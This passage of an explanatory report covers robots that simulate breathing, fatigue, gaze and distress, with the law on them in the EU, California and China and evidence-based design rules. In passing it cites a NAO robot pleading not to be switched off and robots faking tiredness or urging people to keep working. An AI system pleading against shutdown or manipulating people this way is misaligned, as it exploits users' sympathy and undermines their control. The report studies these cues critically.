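or a probability of 50%. If the robot in fact slumps on a timer, the slump is no evidence at all and the probability should have stayed at 10%. A label reading "You are interacting with an AI system" changes neither the 10% nor the nine, so the employee still arrives at 50%. Only information about the slump itself would correct the error, and Article 50 does not require it.

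In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may sometimes distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and that Article 5 could then still apply. But the threshold of significant harm applies in those cases too.

Two other parts of Article 50 affect expressive robots indirectly. Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text. An AI-generated sob would therefore need a mark that software can detect, though listeners might not hear it. The requirement does not cover a robot's slump or tear, because neither is one of these kinds of content.

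Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The maker of the Yansyn-X2, the humanoid that sheds a tear, says the robot's software analyses the tone of a conversation. If that software inferred sadness from a resident's voice, a European care home using the robot would have to tell residents about the emotion recognition. A private owner would not, because the rule exempts purely personal use. The rule applies to detecting people's feelings, so the care home would not have to explain the robot's tear.

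Consumer law may be more useful than the AI Act against a display that makes people spend money. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics. The Commission notes that consumer law's duties to inform apply even when it is obvious that a product uses AI. Authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, without proving significant harm. Authorities could have a case if a home robot faked exhaustion to sell its owner a larger battery. The directive would not help the warehouse employee, who is not acting as a consumer.

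### California's chatbot law and its ban on some toys

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

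This definition does not require a screen, so a talking companion robot that remembers its owner could qualify. One exemption supports this reading because it covers stand-alone speakers with voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. That exemption would not cover a crying robot companion. The warehouse robot would probably be exempt because a business uses it only for its operations, and a breathing plush robot that cannot talk is not a chatbot.

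Even if a robot qualifies, its operator must tell users that they are not dealing with a human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were. NAO has a plastic body and fixed eyes, so it is very unlikely to mislead anyone in this way, even if it says it is scared of the dark. Operators must also tell any user they know is a minor that they are interacting with AI, and must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

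Anyone injured by a violation of this law can sue without waiting for a regulator. A California Assembly analysis lists the remedies as a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

A newer law bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 10 September 2026, which defines a toy as any physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. As an ordinary statute, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force as of early December 2026. It expires on 1 January 2031.

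The ban depends on whether a toy can hold a conversation, so a talking toy robot that formed a relationship with a child would be illegal even if it never claimed to have feelings. A furry toy that whimpered and trembled when its owner put it down would remain legal if it could not converse. New York legislators were also considering proposals that could affect AI toys, according to The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), a toy-industry summary from June.

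### China's rules on humanlike AI services

China published draft rules on humanlike AI in late December 2025. The draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). The government adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*). Five agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them jointly (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

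Unlike California, China requires some checks before launch. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers must assess a humanlike service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace authority before starting the service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, adds that the measures limit how models behave and make providers liable if they do not comply.

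The measures regulate services, including those a company delivers through a robot. They could well apply to a humanoid that holds emotional conversations with the public, so the maker of a crying robot might have to assess the risk that users become dependent on it. They probably wouldn't apply to a robot arm that simulates breathing while it hands over parts, because it offers no comparable emotional service.

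### Cues that no specific rule addresses

None of these binding rules requires the bodily or emotional states a robot displays to match anything in the robot. Each rule applies because of something other than the display, such as a conversation, a sale, a recording or serious harm.

| Cue | Closest binding rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing or heartbeat in a robot without AI | Consumer law, if the seller misleads buyers | The effect on people who did not buy the robot |
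| Feigned effort, fatigue or slow thinking | Article 5, if significant harm is likely | Getting people to wait longer or do a little extra work |
| Gaze that hurries or unsettles people | Article 5, with the same threshold | Small effects on many everyday decisions |
| Tears, pleading or a sad face | Article 50(3), if the robot also reads people's emotions | Whether the display reflects anything in the robot |
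| Closed eyes while a camera records | Data protection law, which covers the recording | The false signal that nobody is watching |

The gap is widest for cues whose effects are small and widespread. If robots that slumped as if tired led each of 10,000 warehouse employees to carry one extra box a day, the robots' owners would gain 10,000 lifts a day, but no single employee would be likely to suffer significant harm. Article 5 can cover harm to groups, but under the Commission's narrow reading such a small burden probably would not count, however many people shared it.

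## What rules should designers follow?

The law leaves most simulated cues to designers' judgement. Experiments on breathing, gaze, effort and distress suggest six rules. Some are published proposals and others are inferences from the findings. Nobody has yet tested whether following all six helps people calibrate their trust.

1. Link a display to a real state whenever people may act on it. An employee who sees a robot slump on a timer may carry boxes for a machine that is nowhere near its limit. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, propose narrowing the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do. Limiting the rule to displays that people act on is an inference.
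2. Give important information in a plain form too. People often misread a robot's silent gestures. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, recommend simple cues, such as lights, for a robot's status.
3. Make the eyes show when the cameras record. Of three stories about deceptive robots, readers condemned the one about secret filming most strongly. This rule applies Kaminski and colleagues' published principle of honest anthropomorphism.
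4. Keep displays of distress away from requests for money, data or continued use. NAO's plea not to be switched off led some people to leave it on. This rule is an inference, although Berzuk and colleagues also want designers to protect users' freedom to decide.
5. Let users turn cues down or off. Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, propose this because some people find a friendly robot motivating and others find it false.
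6. Test the robot in person with the people who will use it, and test what they predict as well as what they say. Winkle and colleagues recommend testing in person. Testing predictions is an inference from the many studies that measured trust without measuring whether it was correct.

### Showing people what a robot is doing

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see its current priorities. Their robot, R5, a small tracked vehicle with a moving head, searches for people. Its software has six "drives", or goals. One starts a routine of movements and coloured lights when a sensor detects heat that could come from a person. Another stops the robot and signals for help when its motors draw too much current. A diagram on a screen highlighted each drive as it became active.

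In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and 23 of them also saw the diagram. In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, 27 of them with the diagram on a monitor. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers without knowing who had seen the diagram.

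| | Video only | Video and diagram | Live robot only | Live robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanation (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought it was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

(The paper gives both accuracy scores out of 6, although it says that the live experiment counted one more question.)

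The diagram nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments (*p* = 0.0065 and 0.0013). Part of the gain may come from reading the labels on the drives, such as "Detect Human", since one question asked what the robot's task was. The labels would still help someone who meets an unfamiliar robot. The live result is slightly less certain because the researchers switched the monitor on and off for whole periods instead of assigning each visitor at random.

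Many people still misunderstood R5 with the diagram in front of them. Wortham's 2018 thesis, *Using Other Minds*, covers a longer series of experiments and reports that accuracy never rose above 59%. Seeing the robot's real priorities also did not make people think of it more as a machine. Online, the diagram made them more likely to say that the robot was thinking (*p* = 0.05), and the difference in the live experiment was too small to distinguish from chance.

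People can also feel that they understand a robot without understanding it. In Wortham's thesis, people who watched a robot on video were much more confident that they understood its behaviour when it spoke about its internal processing. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. In a later experiment, *SHRIMP* (2026), people rated a robot doing household tasks as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan (*p* = 0.026), but this rating does not show whether they could predict its next step. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which developed a questionnaire for such ratings, advises researchers to distinguish how transparent a robot seems from how predictable it is.

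### A tired posture with a real cause

An invented example shows how a designer could link a bodily display to a real state. A home robot carries laundry and shopping. Its motors cut out at 80°C to prevent damage, and its shoulders begin to sink when the hottest motor reaches 65°C. The depth of the slump, from 0 for upright to 1 for complete, is

$$s(T) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{T - 65}{80 - 65}\right)\right)$$

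where *T* is the temperature of the hottest motor in degrees Celsius. At 71°C, the slump is 0.4 of the way to complete. If a complete slump lowers the shoulders by 30 degrees, they have sunk by 12. The robot straightens up again only as the motor cools, and no other part of its software can trigger the posture.

Existing robots already come close to having a display that starts at one temperature and ends at another. According to Maxtronics' *Diagnosis effect*, a NAO whose leg motors overheat moves into a safe posture, its motors go slack, and it cannot wake up until the error clears. iCub Tech describes a warning limit for iCub's motors, at which a programmer can have the robot reduce the current, and a separate hardware fault for overheating. The display would fit naturally between two limits like iCub's.

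The home robot's slump could help it cool down, as well as serve as a signal, if the posture took weight off its hottest motor. The operators of Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid, have to watch its motor temperatures constantly and postpone work when the torso or legs get too hot. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (2019) describes software that searches for postures in which the hot motors can recover, and reports that it worked on the real robot.

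Owners would still need to learn how to read the slump, because it is a valid cue for the motor's temperature but a less valid one for how soon the robot will stop. At 72.5°C, the robot is halfway to its complete slump. It has five minutes left if a heavy basket is warming the motor by 1.5 degrees a minute, but if it is carrying a single towel, the motor may settle at 73°C and never cut out.

### Auditing the posture

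An audit of this robot has two parts, because the posture could follow the temperature perfectly and owners could still misread it.

The engineers begin by recording the robot's temperature, its posture and any stops once a second for several weeks of normal use. Some robots already collect much of this data. Maxtronics' *ALBodyTemperature* describes software that checks NAO's joints and battery and raises an alert if any of them is hot. In the home robot's log, the engineers look for slumps below 65°C, times when the robot was upright above 65°C, and stops without a slump. A stop without a slump may have another cause, such as an empty battery, which the posture wasn't designed to show.

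They then test whether owners can predict the robot's stops. A random half of the owners get the robot with the posture, and the other half get one that stays upright until it cuts out. At random moments, a researcher asks how likely the robot is to stop in the next five minutes. A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

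$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the robot stopped and 0 if it did not, and *n* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that, out of 100 moments, the robot stops soon after 20. It is at least half slumped at 25 of the 100. It stops soon after 15 of those 25, but soon after only five of the other 75.

| What owners forecast | Brier score |
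|---|---|
| No posture to see, so always 20% | 0.16 |
| 60% when the robot is half slumped or more, 7% otherwise | 0.11 |
| 100% when the robot is half slumped or more, 30% otherwise | 0.19 |

The signal is equally accurate in the middle and bottom rows, and the engineers' log would look the same for both. Owners in the middle row read the posture well, and it helps them. Owners in the bottom row predict worse than people who see no signal, because they take every slump as a sign of an immediate stop and worry too much the rest of the time.

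The researchers should also ask owners to rate the robot's advice, for example about which clothes to wash together. If the slump lowers their opinion of the advice, a cue about motor temperature is making them distrust an unrelated ability. A third group of owners could have a plain warning light, to test whether the robot needs a bodily display.

### A slump or a light?

A posture that accurately reflects a robot's condition can still suggest suffering. In *ELEGNT*, many participants said the robot with expressive movements reminded them of a puppy or a child, and some described it as having drives and needs of its own. The home robot's owner could correctly conclude that a motor is hot but also wrongly believe the robot is in pain. An owner who bought the robot because of a bad back might then carry the laundry themselves.

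Lewis and colleagues suggest using emotional displays to prevent such misunderstandings, especially while a robot calibrates itself or shuts down. For instance, a robot could look content as it powers down. That might reassure the owner, but it would use another simulated cue to correct a false impression.

A warning light avoids most of the problem because few people feel sympathy for a light. Schreiter and colleagues compared two versions of a wheeled robot, one that used only the strip of lights on its base and one with a NAO humanoid robot mounted on top that gestured, turned its head and spoke. They tested these with 97 people who watched videos online and 139 people at a science museum in Munich.

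| Message | Understood from the lights | Understood from NAO |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| The robot is about to turn | 33% | 77% |
| An error has occurred | 77% | 91% |

The researchers conclude that lights work equally well for simple states such as errors, although their own test found a significant difference in NAO's favour. Their better evidence for lights comes from a test in which an object blocked the robot's path. In that test, 77% of people recognised an error from a red light, compared with 54% when NAO pointed and spoke, and 28% when it only pointed. The home robot's slump is also a silent gesture, so people might misread it as often as NAO's pointing. The comparison is a little unfair to NAO, because it was asking for help and people who thought it wanted attention were not far wrong.

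Both versions were also much harder to understand in person. People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell more for the lights than for NAO. A company that tested its warning light only on video would therefore overestimate how many owners would understand it.

The best option for the home robot is probably a light and a few spoken words. The NAO robot already says "Motor hot" when a joint is overheating, according to *NAO Messages*, a list of its spoken warnings. This tells the owner which part has a problem without suggesting that it hurts. The slump could be optional, for people who like it.

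### An exercise coach that admits it is a machine

Designers can also change what a robot says about its feelings. British Standard BS 8611 advises against unnecessary humanlikeness, and some researchers have turned its approach into a procedure called ethical risk assessment. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022) applies the procedure to an imaginary robot teddy bear and a real toy, Purrble. Winkle and colleagues applied it to the humanoid robot Pepper, used as an exercise coach. They identified three main risks: users might believe the robot has feelings, overestimate how well it can judge their exercises, or dislike its manner so much that they refuse to use it.

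To find out what drawbacks reducing these risks might have, the researchers showed 121 people three videos of Pepper coaching an actor who played a patient with arthritis. In the higher-risk version, Pepper said it was pleased to meet the patient and sympathised with her. In the lower-risk version, it mentioned that it had been programmed, talked about the difficulties other people have with exercise, and suggested that her therapist would be impressed. In the control version, it made no social conversation.

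| Average rating (1 to 5) | Control | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Responsibility it should have for monitoring the patient | 2.34 | 2.71 | 2.94 |

The lower-risk version of Pepper, which admitted to being a machine, kept about four-fifths of the gain in goodwill and likeability and was not rated significantly less trustworthy than the higher-risk version. The responsibility ratings are more worrying, because people would give the sociable versions more responsibility for watching over a patient even though all three versions had the same abilities. The more honest wording removed only about two-fifths of that increase.

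The lower-risk script also has a weakness. If the therapist never hears about the exercises, "your therapist would be impressed" may be untrue. The robot would then be making a false claim about someone else instead of itself, which Danaher calls external state deception.

In an earlier study, participants exercised with Pepper in person, and some thought it deceptive for the robot to comment on their movements when it was not really monitoring them. In an exercise coach, this kind of deception may matter more than pretending to have feelings, because a patient who trusts false feedback could hurt themselves.

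The videos cannot show that the new script reduced deception, because the great majority of viewers thought none of the versions was deceptive. In the earlier study, nine of the 24 people who met the control version called even that version deceptive but acceptable. Winkle and colleagues suspect that deception is easier to dismiss on a screen, so they recommend testing in person. The two studies also gave people different answer choices, which could explain part of the gap.

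Preferences varied too much for one design to suit everyone. Of 120 participants, 67 found the higher-risk version the most motivating, while about a third chose the lower-risk one. Some who found a sociable version most motivating would still rather have worked with the control. A setting would let each person choose a version, but companies would still choose the default, which many owners never change.

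### When telling people is not enough

These rules might seem pointless if people respond to cues they know are artificial. Berzuk and colleagues argue that consent requires information, an understanding of it and a free choice. A social robot can undermine the understanding and the choice even when its maker provides the information, because its movements and expressions trigger social instincts that persist when people know the cues are artificial.

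Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars. In Canadian law, a business that serves alcohol has a duty to protect its customers, because it profits from a product that weakens their judgement. By the same reasoning, they argue, a company that profits from a robot's social influence should not leave users to protect themselves. As evidence of that influence, they cite a 2016 experiment in which people knew they could quit a boring task at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed.

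The argument is theoretical and goes further than the experiments. People can respond to a cue without losing control over a decision. Simulated breathing raised students' heart rates, but most people who heard NAO's plea still tried to switch it off. Some people in the boring experiment said they obeyed because they thought the robot could not cope with anything unexpected, which is a practical reason rather than an instinct.

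Still, even a modest influence matters when a company can choose when to use it. A robot that says it is lonely and then asks to keep its recordings of the owner is using sympathy to get data. A delay between the remark and the request would at least let the sympathy fade, whereas a longer privacy notice would not remove it. Berzuk and colleagues also warn that one-sided attachments can lead people to buy things, though the studies they cite concern online celebrities and their followers.

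The rule also applies to accurate displays. Suppose the home robot's maker sells a cooling fan. A robot slumping at 75°C does need the fan, but the owner may buy it out of pity. The robot should still slump, because the posture is informative, but it should wait until its motors have cooled to mention the fan.

Consent is even weaker when one person gives it and another is affected. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a NAO robot that helps an autistic child practise social skills. The parents may have to accept the company's terms or do without the robot. Even if they understand the robot well, the child may not, and testing with parents alone would not reveal this.

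Designers can make a robot's cues about its cameras honest more easily than its cues about feelings. Engineers can log the robot's eyelid position and the state of every camera, then count the minutes of recording with the eyelids closed, which should be zero. If the robot needs a camera to avoid stairs, its eyes should stay open whenever it moves. The microphone needs a separate indicator light.

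### Appealing faces sell

Companies may resist these rules because buyers choose robots for other reasons. Yip and Macdonald (2026), in *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, tested faces and voices for Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail. Twenty-four volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that overlaid five kinds of face on the robot and added five kinds of sound. They ranked the combinations by how clearly each expressed an emotion, how much empathy it evoked and how well its parts suited each other.

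According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), people liked animal-like and anime-style faces best. They said reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. People found human sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds but liked them less.

If customers behave the same way in shops, a robot with clear signals will have no advantage over one with a charming but uninformative face. The study involved only 24 people, and none of them had to live with the robot or rely on its signals. Owners might care more about clarity after their robot has stopped a few times without explanation. Still, the study suggests that companies have little commercial reason to make cues accurate unless a regulator or a large buyer such as a hospital asks them to.

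A robot's cues can also be both appealing and accurate, since an anime face could show a hot motor as easily as a feigned mood. But an appealing design may draw attention away from information about the robot's state. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on a robot, people found it more likeable and intelligent, although it behaved almost identically. They also understood the robot better, perhaps because they watched it more closely, but they paid less attention to the display of its internal state. *The prevalence and potential problem of cuteness*, which compares robot dogs with real breeds, also urges designers to consider the drawbacks of cute robots as well as the benefits.

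### Where the rules should give way

A robot's display need not reflect its real state if nobody uses the display to make a decision. For example, a plush robot that breathes slowly to calm its owner would work less well if its breathing sped up as the battery drained. This illustrates Wortham and Theodorou's finding, in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, that transparency, trust and utility have a complex relationship, particularly outside industry.

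Dementia care is a harder case, because a person may enjoy a robot cat's company because they believe it is alive. No study has shown that the benefit depends on this belief. Even so, correcting a contented person every morning could cause distress for little gain, and a carer can reasonably leave the belief alone. This exception applies to the cat's breathing and purring, but not to whimpering that continues until the owner renews a subscription.

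Some cues should have no off switch. Owners should be able to silence a sigh, but not a warning that a motor is about to cut out while the robot is carrying something heavy. They also should not be able to turn off a recording light, because one member of a household could then use the robot to spy on another.

Designers may also have a good reason to make a robot show distress when someone needs to stop what they are doing. If a toddler reaches for a hot motor, a cry of pain could prevent a burn, although a loud warning might work just as well. This use of distress protects the child, unlike a plea to stay switched on, which usually benefits the company.

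Testing a robot with its intended users can be risky when they are young children or people with dementia. Winkle and colleagues studied only adults who were not vulnerable, which is a sensible first step. But healthy adults may see through a cue that would mislead the intended users, so a small supervised trial with those users should follow before the robot goes on sale.

The case for letting a robot look away while it records is strongest when its camera detects falls in a bathroom. An older person may want that protection without feeling stared at. The robot could turn its head to the wall but keep a clearly visible recording light on, so that the person doesn't think the camera is off.
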